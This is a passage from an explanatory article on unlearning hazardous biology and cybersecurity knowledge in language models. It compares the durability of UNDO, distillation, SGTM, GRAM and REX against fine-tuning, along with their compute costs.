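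More damage made the capability harder to regain, but the repair took more computation. An α of 0.2 helped noticeably for Korean, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% as much computation. That is a modest saving for a developer that wants full durability. UNDO is more useful to a developer that can accept less durability, or that wants a trial requiring little computation before a complete run.

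The results were weaker in the only test on a realistic model. The researchers used MaxEnt or RMU to unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge in Gemma 2 2B, then shrank every weight by a quarter and distilled. The resulting models resisted seven kinds of fine-tuning better than models that had only undergone unlearning. But UNDO lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between durability and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, because they used only 0.015% as much text as its original pretraining. A developer with its own corpus and computing power could do more, but this explanation is untested.

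A commenter on *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, the LessWrong post about the paper, called the UNDO results underwhelming. The commenter guessed that damaging only the right weights could give nearly the same durability for 1% of the pretraining computation. That would be a large improvement, but developers would again have to find the right weights.

### Which methods are still open after a late finding

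SGTM and GRAM cannot help with a model that has already finished pretraining. A developer that decides to retrain could use one of them in place of a plain filter, especially if it does not trust its labels or also wants a version for vetted researchers. This would be risky because the largest model in these studies had 5 billion parameters, and the studies measured only how well the models predicted text.

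A developer that did not prepare can use REX if its model has experts, or unlearning followed by distillation with any model design. REX is much cheaper, and Jin and colleagues tested it on models large enough to be useful. It is better suited to a model that the developer will host or still has to post-train than to one whose weights will be released publicly. There is a stronger case that distillation into a new network removes the capability, but the clearest results come from a model with 100 million parameters.

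Distillation is easiest to justify when the developer was going to do it anyway. Companies often distil a large model into a smaller one that costs less to run, and Lee and colleagues point out that applying unlearning to the large model first adds little to the expense. The developer could then release the smaller model and restrict access to the original. For a capability such as writing exploits, the developer would first need a version of the large model that can no longer write them but can still program, and no one has demonstrated this.
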